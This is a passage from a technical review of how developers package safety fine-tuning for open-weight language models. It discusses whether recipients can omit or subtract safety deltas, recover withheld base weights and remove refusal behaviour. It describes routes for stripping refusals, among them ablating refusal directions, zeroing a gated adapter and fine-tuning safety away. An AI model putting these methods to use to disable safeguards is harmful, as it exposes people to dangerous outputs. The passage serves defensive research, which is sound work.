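LLaMA, Alpaca and Beaver are close to a real example of P, C and S. Alpaca is LLaMA with instruction tuning but no safety guidelines, and Beaver is Alpaca with further training, largely for safety. A recipient who omitted the delta between Alpaca and Beaver would be back at 42.0% on harmful requests, and one who omitted the whole delta between LLaMA and Beaver would be back at 31.7%. Instruction tuning on its own seems to have made the model more harmful, presumably because a model that has learned to answer requests also answers harmful ones. So omitting a joint delta gives a hostile recipient less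 than omitting a safety delta does.

Omitting the delta changed little for Mistral, because the fine-tuned version was not much safer than its base. This fits the earlier finding that Mistral relied for safety on its system prompt, which the malicious instruction replaced in this test.

The rates are poor evidence of how useful the harmful replies were. One grader judged each reply without seeing the request, so it could flag an offensive ramble that answered nothing. The graders also disagreed. On the harmful requests from one collection, one grader flagged 17.7% of Llama-2-7B's replies and another flagged 44.7%. A StrongREJECT score, which accounts for how specific and convincing an answer is, would probably show a larger gap between a pretrained model and an instruction-tuned one.

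All these models date from 2023. A pretrained model of 2026 has learned far more, and a skilled user can presumably get more out of it without instruction tuning. But omitting the delta can't restore anything the base never learned. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered dangerous material out of the pretraining data, which puts the safeguard into the base itself, so someone who omits the delta still has the filtered model.

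### Does a delta add risk if the base was already public?

If recipients can always get the base model by not applying the delta, one could argue that publishing the delta adds no risk. A malicious person could already run the base model, and the release only gives them the option of a model that refuses them.

This is a case of what policy documents call marginal risk. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as the extent to which a release increases risk to society beyond what existing models and other technologies already pose. The 2025 edition reported a high-level consensus that this was the right way to judge openness. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, likewise consider the added risk minimal when a model only reproduces abilities that are cheap and easy to get elsewhere. (Their framework comes from Concordia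 AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models itself and so has a stake in the answer.)

For a safety delta, the argument is nearly right, except that a malicious person might use the two models together. Zhou and colleagues found that access to both a base model and its safer version allowed more harm than the base alone, with a harmful rate of 37.0% for the Llama 2 pair. The same was true of Alpaca and Beaver, which differ mainly in safety, so even a delta that contained only refusals might add some risk.

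The argument is much weaker for a joint delta, because the delta also adds ability. If a recipient can keep the added ability without the refusals, which is a separate question from omission, they end up with something like C, a capable model that nobody had published. Assessing the added risk therefore requires comparing the public base with the most dangerous model somebody could make from the release, rather than with the release as shipped.

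How much this matters depends on what it would cost the recipient to add the ability themselves. Alpaca's fine-tuning was so cheap that a ready-made delta saved a malicious person very little. Deltas can hold much more now. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), these two open-weight models learned to reason and use tools after pretraining, through reinforcement learning techniques similar to those behind OpenAI's o3. Without tools, gpt-oss-120b solved 50.4% of the problems in a 2025 mathematics competition at its lowest reasoning setting and 92.5% at its highest. The gap suggests how much of the ability comes from reasoning at length, although it isn't a comparison with the pretrained model. Few recipients could afford to teach a model to reason this way from scratch.

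OpenAI released the gpt-oss models without a separate delta, but it considered the same question and made the right comparison. It trained the refusals out of an internal copy of gpt-oss-120b and trained the copy further in biology. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model, unmodified, came close to matching the altered copy. OpenAI concluded that its release was unlikely to significantly advance the biological capabilities of open models.

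The baseline for this comparison moves, though. OpenAI at first compared gpt-oss mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 when other labs released them partway through the assessment. Those releases reduced the added risk of gpt-oss, and gpt-oss in turn reduces the added risk of the next open model. If each lab publishes a model slightly more capable than those already available, every release can pass the test while the total risk keeps growing. Both the *International AI Safety Report 2026* and Tse and colleagues warn about this, and Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically.

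Tse and colleagues also object that a comparison on the day of release can't establish how much harm a model will do later, after others have fine-tuned it. They ask developers to test again whenever post-training methods change materially. A new joint delta on an old base would often be such a change, so a reassuring assessment of the base wouldn't carry over to the delta.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) calls it unclear how much risk open-weight models add compared with closed ones, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that most evaluations do not systematically compare models with what was available before. So even if the base was already public, the claim that a joint delta adds no risk needs evidence about that particular delta.

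### Recovering a base that was never released

A recipient who has only merged weights can't simply leave the delta out, because one merged model isn't enough to determine how much of each weight came from the delta. A merged weight of 0.031, for example, could be a base weight of 0.030 plus a change of 0.001, or 0.028 plus 0.003.

A recipient can recover a private base model from several merged fine-tunes of it. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen, 2024) considers a developer who keeps a base private, fine-tunes it several times with LoRA, and publishes only the merged models. Each published model is the same base plus a low-rank change, and with enough of them, very few bases are compatible with the whole set. Horwitz and colleagues used this to recover the hidden weights almost exactly, without access to the adapters or training data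 and without running the models.

They tested the idea on three models whose original weights were in fact public, so that they could check the answer:

| Hidden source | What it does | Merged models used |
|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer | Classifies images | 5 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Generates images | 5 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on example answers | Generates text | 12 |
| Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on pairs of answers | Generates text | 8 |

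The last row is the closest to safety fine-tuning, since developers often use pairs of answers to teach refusals. There the typical squared error in a recovered weight was about 10⁻²², or an error of about 10⁻¹¹ in the weight itself. Neighbouring bfloat16 values near 0.02 are about 10⁻⁴ apart, so for practical purposes the recovery was exact. The recovered model's replies to 100 test prompts were also nearly the same as the original's. Matching the replies reliably required eight merged models.

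The Stable Diffusion test was the most realistic because the fine-tuned versions came from a public website where users share them. Recovery also worked, with some loss of quality, when those versions used adapters of different ranks. If a model came from a different base, Horwitz and colleagues could identify it and leave it out.

Their assumptions still exclude most language model releases. The developer has to publish several models fine-tuned from the same hidden base, all with LoRA, so the method can't recover the base from a single release. Full fine-tuning can change every weight independently, so it doesn't leave the simple structure that recovery depends on, and Horwitz and colleagues think it is probably the hardest case. Recovery presumably also requires high-precision weights. Errors as small as 10⁻¹¹ suggest that the merged files in the Mistral test held much more than 16 bits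 per weight, and rounding them to bfloat16 would obscure that structure.

In 2024, Horwitz and colleagues knew of no developer who had released several versions of a language model with LoRA safety training while keeping the base private. They warned that this might happen, because labs were publishing models in several versions and LoRA was becoming a standard way to make them. They knew of no defence, but suggested that developers might find a training method that would make recovering the base require an impractical number of merged models. A developer with a private base can also avoid the problem by using full fine-tuning or publishing only one version.

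Adapters from other people don't help to recover a developer's private base. Users have fine-tuned OpenAI's gpt-oss models many times, but all those versions start from gpt-oss as OpenAI released it, including its refusal training. Comparing them would at best recover the released model, which anyone can already download.

### Getting the behaviour back without the weights

For many purposes, a recipient doesn't need the original weights. On 5 August 2025, OpenAI published only the final, safety fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b. Less than two weeks later, Jack Morris, a Cornell Tech doctoral student and Meta researcher, released a version of the smaller model that generates text much as a pretrained model does (VentureBeat, 2025). He made it with an update of about 60 million numbers, or 0.3% of the model's 21 billion weights. He reasoned that if most of what the model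 learned in pretraining was still in its weights, a small change should be enough to bring it out.

The altered model no longer reasons step by step before answering, and continues ordinary text instead. It also produces material the original would refuse to write. In short tests, Morris got it to reproduce passages word for word from three of the six copyrighted books he tried, which suggests the text came from pretraining and survived all later training.

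The reversal was incomplete. The altered model sometimes still behaves like a polite chatbot when a user lays out a prompt as a conversation with an assistant. With OpenAI's chat template, it can still work through reasoning tasks, though less well than before. OpenAI never released the real base model, so nobody outside the company can check how close the result is to it. Morris stated that he had recovered "the base model's *distribution* with some error" and not its weights.

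The distribution is the set of probabilities that a model assigns to possible next tokens. Two models with different weights can have nearly the same distribution, just as 2 + 6 and 3 + 5 give the same sum. If P is OpenAI's private base and S = P + Δ is the released model, then adding Morris's small update u gives

S + u = P + Δ + u.

u can recover the behaviour of P without recovering its weights. It only has to counteract the effect of Δ on the text, which it can do while leaving nearly all of Δ in place. To recover the weights, u would have to equal −Δ, cancelling every change that OpenAI made.

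OpenAI's file may not contain enough information to recover P exactly. More than 90% of the weights in the gpt-oss models are stored at 4.25 bits per weight, and OpenAI did the later training in that format. If the pretrained weights had a higher precision, as is usual, many slightly different bases would be compatible with the released weights.

*Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) provides more direct evidence that a model's old behaviour can return without its old weights. In its experiments, a model's weights were edited to change its behaviour, and the edited model was then trained further. In some cases, much of the old behaviour came back through other changes to the weights, while the edit was still there. Further training changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the edited direction as along random directions. But the cosine similarity between those changes and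 the change that would have reversed the edit averaged only 0.071, so nearly all of the movement was perpendicular to that reversal.

Someone who wants harmful answers cares about behaviour, so the gpt-oss case matters more to them than exact recovery. They also need only a single release, not a family of related models. Exact recovery is useful for subtracting the base weights from the merged weights to get Δ, and for fine-tuning a base with no trace of the developer's safety training.

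Neither kind of recovery restores what was left out of pretraining. OpenAI filtered some harmful material, especially hazardous biology knowledge, out of the pretraining data for the gpt-oss models, so even a perfect copy of the base would lack whatever the filter removed. Filtering therefore protects a private base against recovery in the same way that it protects a public base against a recipient who omits the delta.

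### Which developers publish their base models?

Whether a recipient can omit the safety fine-tuning depends on whether the developer has also published the base model, and practice varies even within one company. Lambert (2026) listed Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Zhipu (now Z.AI) among developers that publish weights in *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard in October. Meta released both pretrained and chat versions of Llama 2, which helps explain why so many safety studies use it.

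DeepSeek still publishes base models. Its V4 model card lists DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, which has 284 billion parameters, so a recipient can download a very large modern model without its later training.

Alibaba withholds the base versions of some of its models. When it released Qwen 3 in spring 2025, it withheld those of the 32-billion-weight model and the largest model. Lambert noted this in *Interconnects*, in a correction to his own earlier article, and added that it had important consequences for research. For the later Qwen3.5 series, Alibaba offers a pretrained-only version of the 9-billion-weight model. The download page for the largest model, which has 397 billion weights, describes its contents as Qwen's post-trained model.

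Moonshot may be moving the same way. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) collection includes the base version of its trillion-weight model. The base had about 4,700 recent downloads, compared with 96,300 for the first instruction-tuned version, so most people evidently want the model that answers questions. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026), a page put up shortly before the successor's July release, listed one planned download and no separate base.

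The most open developers publish far more than the base model. Ai2's *Olmo 3*, from November 2025, comes with the model's whole development process and a way to trace its behaviour to the training data. On 2 December 2026, the European consortium OpenEuroLLM announced Prelude 9B, a base model. According to GeekRadar's *Prelude 9B opens a European AI model's training record* (2026), the release includes earlier checkpoints, training logs and the data from the main training phase, with the final phase's data still to come.

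OpenAI is the clearest example of the opposite approach, since it published no base model for either gpt-oss model. A lab that withholds the base model can't ship its safety fine-tuning as a delta, because recipients would have nothing to add it to. They get merged weights instead, so any adapter they train is built on a model that already refuses. Removing that adapter only gives them back OpenAI's safety-tuned model, and they have to change its weights to undo the refusals.

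## Can the refusals be removed while the useful part of the delta is kept?

A hostile recipient of a joint delta most wants to remove only the refusals, because by leaving out the whole delta they would also lose the instruction-following, reasoning or coding skill it adds.

### What a joint delta hides

If a weight is 1.00 in the base model, instruction tuning adds 0.30, and safety tuning then subtracts 0.05, the finished weight is 1.25. If the developer ships the two changes as separate files, a recipient can omit the second and get exactly 1.30, the weight before safety tuning.

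A joint delta shows only the total, +0.25. This could be 0.30 − 0.05, 0.20 + 0.05, 0.25 + 0 or 1.00 − 0.75, and the total alone doesn't determine which split is right. Looking at more weights doesn't help, because each one adds one known total and two unknown parts. A model with 7 billion weights gives 7 billion equations with 14 billion unknowns.

To make progress, the recipient needs to know more about what safety tuning does. If it changed only a few weights, or moved the weights only in directions that instruction tuning left alone, the recipient would have far less to work out. The recipient may not need to find the 1.30 either. Jack Morris altered gpt-oss to restore much of a base model's behaviour without recovering the base model's weights. Someone who wants harmful answers would likewise settle for any change that stops the refusals and keeps the model's abilities.

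### Evidence that safety is a small, separate change

*What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) measured what a safety delta would contain. It compared three kinds of safety training applied to instruction-tuned models: supervised tuning on example refusals, direct preference optimisation (DPO) on pairs of answers, and unlearning, which trains the model towards the good answer and away from the bad one.

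Most of the experiments used small models and an artificial language. Each input combined tasks with material to perform them on, and the combination determined whether the input was unsafe, just as a request to "design" something is harmful if the thing is a bomb but not if it is a bicycle. The models learned to perform the tasks in safe inputs and to answer unsafe inputs with a single "null" token.

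The analysis focused on the MLP (feed-forward) layers. All three methods changed these layers only slightly, and the change had almost no effect on safe inputs. Its effect on unsafe inputs was much larger. It pushed their activations in directions that the instruction-tuned weights hardly produced, so unsafe inputs formed a separate cluster.

Jain and colleagues then multiplied the safety delta by a factor α before adding it to the instruction-tuned weights. In the one-weight example, α = 0 gives 1.30, α = 1 gives 1.25 and α = 2 gives 1.20. As α rose, the safe and unsafe clusters moved further apart, while behaviour on safe inputs stayed much the same. Raising α above 1 made the model with supervised tuning more resistant to jailbreaks without reducing its performance on safe inputs.

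This suggests that the strength of safety tuning can be adjusted separately, so someone could also reduce it. But Jain and colleagues could adjust it because they had the model from before safety tuning, which the recipient of a joint delta doesn't have. A one-token refusal is also far simpler than a real one, which may make the separation look cleaner than it is in practice. They also checked real models by comparing Meta's pretrained Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with the chat versions. The chat models again formed separate clusters, but the weight difference between each pretrained model and its chat version is a joint delta, so this comparison can't show whether its safety part is separate from its useful part.

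*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) provides more direct evidence. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, refusal depended on a single direction in the activations, and the models largely stopped refusing when it was removed. Such chat models have had both instruction tuning and safety tuning, so they are what a recipient gets by applying a joint delta. The finding suggests that refusals can be removed selectively without knowing which part of the delta came from safety tuning. How much ability remains afterwards, and whether that changes with a model's size, is a separate question.

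A developer can also build the separation in from the start. Liang, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors*, instruction-tuned three pretrained models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They then trained four copies of each: one towards helpful answers, one away from them, one towards harmless answers and one away from those. Subtracting the weights within each opposing pair gave one "preference vector" for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, which they added back in adjustable amounts:

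new model = instruction-tuned model + a × helpfulness vector + b × harmlessness vector.

Varying a and b independently from −1 to +1 on Llama 3.1 8B changed the model's helpfulness and harmlessness smoothly. If a developer shipped the two vectors as separate files, a recipient could remove the safety simply by dropping the −0.05. If the developer added the vectors together first, the recipient would again have only their sum.

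Even these separately trained changes interfere with each other to some extent. On Llama 3.2 3B, the two vectors together raised the helpfulness score from 0.25 to 1.39 and the harmlessness score from −2.27 to 3.59. Higher scores are better, and the units are arbitrary. Adding a third vector, for honesty, raised helpfulness further to 2.27. Adding a fourth, for psychologically supportive answers, lowered helpfulness to 1.01, which is below the score with two vectors.

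Training a model away from a behaviour is not the exact reverse of training it towards that behaviour. On Llama 3.1 8B, the two weight changes for harmlessness had a cosine similarity of −0.68, where exact opposites would have −1. So a recipient who trained the refusals out of a model would not retrace the developer's steps to 1.30, but might still end the refusals.

The training method also affects whether there is one safety vector to look for. When Liang and colleagues repeated DPO training with different random seeds, they got almost the same harmlessness vector each time (cosine similarity 0.999). With PPO, a reinforcement learning method, the similarity was only 0.21.

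### Does LoRA keep safety out of the way?

The strongest claim of separation concerns LoRA. Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, took three chat models and trained them to refuse, using only harmful requests and safe replies. They did this once with a LoRA adapter and once by changing all the weights:

| Model | Training | Attack success rate on jailbreaks | Maths | General knowledge (MMLU) |
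|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 34.5% | 71.2% | 70.4% |
| | All weights | 0.1% | 60.4% | 67.2% |
| | LoRA | 1.2% | 70.2% | 69.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 24.6% | 45.8% | 54.5% |
| | All weights | 0.0% | 32.6% | 9.3% |
| | LoRA | 0.2% | 45.6% | 53.5% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | None | 43.1% | 10.0% | 56.8% |
| | All weights | 0.1% | 0.4% | 6.3% |
| | LoRA | 1.1% | 12.6% | 53.4% |

LoRA gave nearly all of the safety with a small loss in ability. Some of the other scores collapsed, but Mou and colleagues found that the models with those scores often refused harmless requests too, so the collapse doesn't mean that they forgot what they knew. Mixing ordinary instructions into the training data prevented most of that collapse but left the models easier to jailbreak.

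They explain LoRA's advantage with geometry. For each weight matrix, they took the eight strongest input directions of both the safety update and the original weights, then calculated the cosine similarity of every pair across the two sets. The largest value was typically below 0.1 for LoRA and generally above 0.4 for training that changed all the weights. They conclude that LoRA's safety update lies in a subspace (a limited set of directions) nearly at right angles to the one the model already uses, so the two hardly interfere.

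The LoRA figure, a cosine similarity below 0.1, means only that the update avoided the model's main directions about as well as a random change would. In a space with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have an absolute cosine similarity of about 0.016. The largest of 64 such values would be about 0.04 by chance, and the largest across all of a model's matrices would be about 0.06. The comparison left out most of the thousands of weaker directions.

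Some evidence still suggests that safety training differs from other fine-tuning. On Llama 3.1 8B, adapters trained on finance or coding examples were more similar to the original weights than the safety adapter was, and they damaged general ability more. The safety adapters also changed activations less than full training did on harmless requests, and more on jailbreaks, which fits Jain and colleagues' findings.

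This is the wrong comparison for a joint delta, though. Mou and colleagues compared the safety update with all the weights of a finished chat model, most of which come from pretraining. Splitting a joint delta would require the safety part to be distinct from the instruction-tuning part, and they didn't measure that. They describe a safety delta for a chat model, and a recipient can omit that delta.

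### Evidence that safety has no place of its own in the weights

In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) looked for a separate safety subspace in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and didn't find one. They were mainly concerned with defence, since several methods try to protect safety by keeping later fine-tuning out of the directions that supposedly hold it.

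The candidate directions came from breaking down two kinds of delta. One was a joint delta, the difference between a pretrained model and its developer's own chat version. The other came from fine-tuning the pretrained model only on safe answers. The directions in each delta were ranked by how much of its size they accounted for.

In the first projection test, they fine-tuned the models further, once on maths problems and once on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each new update that lay along the top-ranked directions. These directions captured about the same share of both updates, and no more than an equal number of random directions did. Directions specific to safety should have captured more of the harmful update. The part along the top directions did have a stronger effect than the part along random ones, but this was true for maths skill as well as for harmfulness.

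The results for Llama 2 7B are less even. Harmful fine-tuning raised the chat model's harmfulness score from 1.74 to 3.41 on a scale from 1 to 5. The part of the update along the top quarter of directions produced 36% of that rise, and the part along random directions produced 10%. For maths accuracy, the top quarter produced about 40% of the gain and random directions about 30%. So the directions that Meta's chat training had changed most had some extra connection with harmfulness, but they were clearly not specific to it.

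In the second projection test, Ponkshe and colleagues examined whether harm could be filtered out. They trained the models on a mixture of maths problems and harmful answers, then deleted the part of the update that lay along the top directions. Harmfulness and maths skill fell together. In the two models they checked, general knowledge held steady and refusals of harmless questions stayed at 3% to 6%, so neither general damage nor excessive caution explains the result. Working on one layer at a time did not separate safety from skill either.

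They also compared whole updates with each other, using an overlap measure. For each update, they kept the smallest set of directions that accounted for a chosen share of its size. If Q₁ and Q₂ are the two sets, with k₁ and k₂ directions in them, then

overlap = (sum of the squared entries of Q₁ᵀQ₂) / (the smaller of k₁ and k₂).

The result is 0 if the sets are at right angles and 1 if one contains the other. Random sets overlap by chance, on average by the larger of k₁ and k₂ divided by the number of dimensions. For example, sets of 100 and 200 random directions in 4,096 dimensions overlap by about 0.05.

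Ponkshe and colleagues reasoned that if safety had its own subspace, the updates from chat training, which makes a model safer, and harmful fine-tuning, which makes it less safe, should both involve it. But these two updates were never the pair that overlapped most in any layer of any model. In the chat models, the maths and harmful updates overlapped most.

This doesn't rule out a small safety component. The maths and harmful updates both came from short training runs on the same starting model, which could by itself make them similar, whereas the developer's chat training was much larger. The measure is also poor at detecting a single shared direction. If two updates have 100 main directions each and share only one, it adds about 0.01 to the overlap, less than the 0.024 expected by chance.

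Their own safety training was also weak. It lowered Llama 2 7B's harmfulness score from 4.27 to 3.54, while Meta's chat version scored 1.74. A delta that adds so little safety is a poor test of whether a safety subspace exists, so the results for the developers' own chat models are stronger evidence.

To check whether the training method mattered, Ponkshe and colleagues safety-trained Llama 3.2 1B with DPO on 10,000 examples and repeated all the weight tests. The results were the same. This is evidence that supervised tuning is not the only method that mixes safety with other learning, but it comes from a single model with about 1 billion parameters.

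These results suggest that the recipient of a joint delta can't isolate the refusals simply by picking out the largest directions in the file, because those directions also affect useful skills.

### One direction or several?

Two papers from 2025 revise the finding that refusal depends on one direction, according to *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions, which they call concept cones, that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A model can therefore stop refusing while its activations still represent the request as harmful, so removing the refusals need not remove everything that safety training taught.

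*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to compare 11 sets of requests that models decline, for reasons such as danger, missing information or inability. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for different sets typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, so they were related but clearly distinct. Yet strengthening almost any of them made the models refuse nearly everything. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording of the refusal, such as whether the model mentioned the law or its lack of a body.

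When Joad and colleagues suppressed the direction for safety refusals, those refusals largely disappeared, but the models still declined about 30% to 50% of incomplete or impossible requests. This selective removal suits a hostile recipient, since a model that declines unanswerable questions is more useful than one that gives made-up answers.

Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, asked how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably. For safety refusals, one was enough in both models they tested, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama 3.1 8B, and adding more helped little. Different methods of calculating the direction produced different directions that worked about equally well. When the models refused harmless requests because they were instructed to refuse everything, even five directions failed. Llama kept refusing, and Qwen's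 text became incoherent.

*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that activations spread over substantially more dimensions when a model refuses harmless requests than when it refuses harmful ones. If that holds generally, correcting a model's excessive caution is harder than removing its safety behavior.

So refusal as a whole has several dimensions, but this hasn't made the safety refusals hard to suppress. A developer also can't protect a joint delta by guarding one direction, because an attacker could use another to suppress the refusals.

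Part of the refusal mechanism may come from pretraining rather than the delta. Joad and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Kissane and colleagues, who found that pretrained models already refuse to a substantial extent and that refusal directions from chat models also work in them. Safety tuning may therefore only strengthen an existing mechanism, which would help explain why such small weight changes can have such a large effect.

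### How both sides can be right

A behaviour can be easy to switch off even if it isn't stored in a separate set of weights. Suppose a model's ability depends on the sum of two weights and its refusals depend on the difference between them. Instruction tuning adds 0.30 to both. Safety tuning subtracts 0.05 from the first and adds 0.05 to the second. The joint delta is +0.25 for the first weight and +0.35 for the second.

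Both weights affect the ability as well as the refusals, so undoing the change to the first would cut the ability the delta added from 0.60 to 0.35. Setting both changes to 0.30 would instead end the refusals and leave the ability at 0.60. A recipient couldn't work this out from the file alone, because they would need to know that refusal depends on the difference between the two changes. They can learn this only by running the model and observing its behavior, which anyone with the weights can do as often as they like.

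Ranking directions by size wouldn't identify the part of the delta that produces refusals either. Instruction tuning accounts for 97% of this delta's squared size, so its largest component is almost entirely about ability. Safety has its own direction here, but it is too small to stand out. Something similar could be true of the models Ponkshe and colleagues tested, although their results don't show this.

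In real models, almost unrelated weight changes can have much the same effect on the activations, as Arazzi and colleagues found with their adapters. A search for one safety region in the weights could therefore fail even if refusal depended on something simple in the activations.

The activation results are harder to reconcile. Jain and colleagues found separate clusters for safe and unsafe inputs, whereas Ponkshe and colleagues found that harmful and maths prompts used largely overlapping sets of directions. Some sets of harmful prompts overlapped more with the maths prompts than with another harmful set. But two groups can vary along the same directions and still have different averages, which is enough to separate them. The overlap result also has the same weakness as before, since one important direction among many would barely affect it.

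Ponkshe and colleagues regard their results as compatible with the work on refusal directions. They accept that someone can find a direction that strongly affects refusal in one fixed model, but they dispute that safety has a stable subspace, separate from other abilities, that survives further fine-tuning.

That distinction favours the attacker. A developer who wants safety to survive other people's fine-tuning needs something stable to protect, while an attacker needs only to change the one fixed model on their own machine. The absence of a safety subspace is therefore a greater problem for defences that rely on one than for selective removal. It would help the developer only if refusals and abilities were so closely linked that suppressing the refusals also damaged the abilities, and some training methods try to create that link.

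The models in all these studies date from 2023 and 2024, and Mou and colleagues state that their analysis doesn't extend to models trained to reason through reinforcement learning. The best newer evidence comes from an internal copy of gpt-oss-120b that OpenAI trained in 2025 to stop refusing. The model remained capable, but OpenAI had also given it extra training in biology, so its test scores can't show how much removing the refusals reduced its ability.

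## Does it matter how the safety was trained and packaged?

Packaging determines what a recipient must do to remove the refusals, and training may affect how well the refusals survive later changes to the weights. A developer can choose the two separately. For example, they can ship the same trained adapter as its own file or merged into the base model.

### Four ways to package refusals

| Packaging | What disables it | What the design gains |
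|---|---|---|
| Separate LoRA adapter | Not loading the file | A small file that the developer can update without touching the base |
| Gated adapter | Not loading it, or holding its gate at zero | Less damage to answers on harmless prompts |
| Side modules | Running the base without them | A base that works exactly as before, and safety of adjustable strength |
| Merged weights | Changing the weights, or running the base if it is public | Nothing extra to load and no extra running time |

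Merging a LoRA adapter into the base model prevents users from leaving the adapter out, but only if the base weights are private. It doesn't make the model refuse more.

An ordinary adapter also changes how the model answers harmless prompts, which can cost it ability. *CLEAR* (2026) presents an adapter that acts mainly on risky prompts. A small network, the gate, reads the activations that the base model produces for a prompt and outputs a number g between 0 and 1. Each adapted weight matrix W then computes

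output = (W + g × Δ) × input,

so a prompt gets almost the plain base model when g is near 0 and the full safety adapter when g is near 1. The gate sets g once, before the answer starts.

The main test used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that already refused most harmful requests. All three kinds of safety training used the same data:

| Version | Attack success rate | Refusals of harmless requests | Maths | General knowledge (MMLU) |
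|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added safety training | 32.3% | 2.8% | 75.1% | 66.8% |
| All weights trained | 2.0% | 10.8% | 66.3% | 63.9% |
| Ordinary LoRA adapter | 0.0% | 6.4% | 66.7% | 64.2% |
| Gated adapter | 0.5% | 4.8% | 73.5% | 63.6% |

The gate saved most of the maths ability that the other two methods lost, but none of the general knowledge. It can also increase unnecessary refusals: on the much smaller Gemma-2-2B-it, the gated model refused 9.6% of harmless requests, compared with 4.4% for the ordinary adapter.

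A gated adapter can't be merged into the base model, because no fixed set of weights can reproduce a gate value g that changes with every prompt. The recipient needs software that runs the gate, and an honest recipient whose software doesn't support it may end up with no added safety. A hostile recipient can set g = 0 to recover the base model exactly. The system already runs the base model briefly on every prompt, since it computes g with the adapter switched off.

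Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, leave the base's weights and activations entirely alone. A small network runs alongside the base, reads its activations and produces its own scores for the possible next tokens. The system then blends the two sets of scores:

final scores = λ × base scores + (1 − λ) × side-module scores.

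At λ = 1, only the base counts. In the best version, a second side module classifies each request as safe or unsafe, and the system uses the safety scores only when the request is classified as unsafe.

They tested this on Zephyr-7B, a 2023 chat model without explicit safety training. The side modules lowered its StrongREJECT score from 0.58 to 0.04, the same as an ordinary LoRA adapter. Its conversation score fell from 7.07 to 6.89 out of 10 with the side modules, and to 6.37 with the adapter. The side modules added less than 2% extra computation. Without the second module, the results were much worse. One early design looked safer than it was because its answers were so poor that StrongREJECT scored them low for being unhelpful.

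The main experiments on both designs tested how the models respond to prompts, not what a recipient who controls the weights could do. As with the policy patch, such a recipient can remove the safety part and fully restore the original model.

### Does the training method affect how long refusals last?

To find out, researchers would train copies of one base model to refuse, using a different method for each copy but the same data, and then give every copy the same further fine-tuning. Most studies do only part of this.

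*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (Nguyen, Dras and Naseem, 2026) compared safety training methods on three pretrained models but did not fine-tune the models again afterward. On Llama 3.1 8B, the attack success rate on a mixture of plain and disguised harmful requests was 34.3% after supervised training, 6.7% when the training examples also included written reasoning about whether to refuse, and 1.2% after ORPO, a method that combines imitation of good answers with a penalty on bad ones. All three versions refused between 34% and 60% of harmless requests that sounded harmful. The ORPO version was trained on a different dataset, with 11,179 pairs of answers rather than 20,000 examples, so the method may not explain the whole gap.

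*Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (2025) likewise applied four methods, including PPO, DPO and ORPO, to the same version of LLaMA 7B. It measured how well safety carried over to unfamiliar requests, and ORPO did worst, according to Nguyen and colleagues. So the methods have no settled ranking even before anyone changes the trained weights.

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, did include further fine-tuning. They trained pretrained models on the same harmful requests with different safe answers. Some models learned stock refusals, and others learned answers that explained what was wrong with the particular request. All of them then had a round of ordinary instruction tuning with no harmful examples. The table gives the share of harmful requests that drew a harmful answer:

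| Base | Safe answers in training | After safety training | After further tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Stock refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| | Specific explanations | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | Stock refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| | Specific explanations | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | Stock refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% |
| | Specific explanations | 35.1% | 60.6% |

The models trained on explanations ended up safer every time, but mostly because they started safer. On Qwen, the share of harmful responses rose more for them (30 points against 26), and on Mistral the two rises were nearly equal. Llama 3 was the only model where the share clearly rose less with explanations.

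Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues suggest that a model learns a stock refusal as an isolated habit, which later training easily overwrites. In their experiments, models learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, and both produced gradients seven to eight times as large as those from a specific explanation. The evidence linking this to forgetting is weaker. Safe answers to which the original model assigned a higher probability tended to survive later training better, but the correlation across all the experiments was only 0.28.

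Safety trained with DPO also faded. The same team used DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.1 and reduced harmful answers to 0.1%, but ordinary instruction tuning then raised them to 75.4%. For Vicuna 1.5, the figures were 7.6% and 48.5%. These models had different starting points and training data from those in the table, so the results don't show whether DPO lasts longer than supervised training. They do show that a near-perfect refusal rate at release doesn't predict how long the refusals will last. This is plausible given Jain and colleagues' finding that supervised training, DPO and unlearning all change the weights only slightly.

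### Why DPO teaches refusal poorly once a harmful answer has begun

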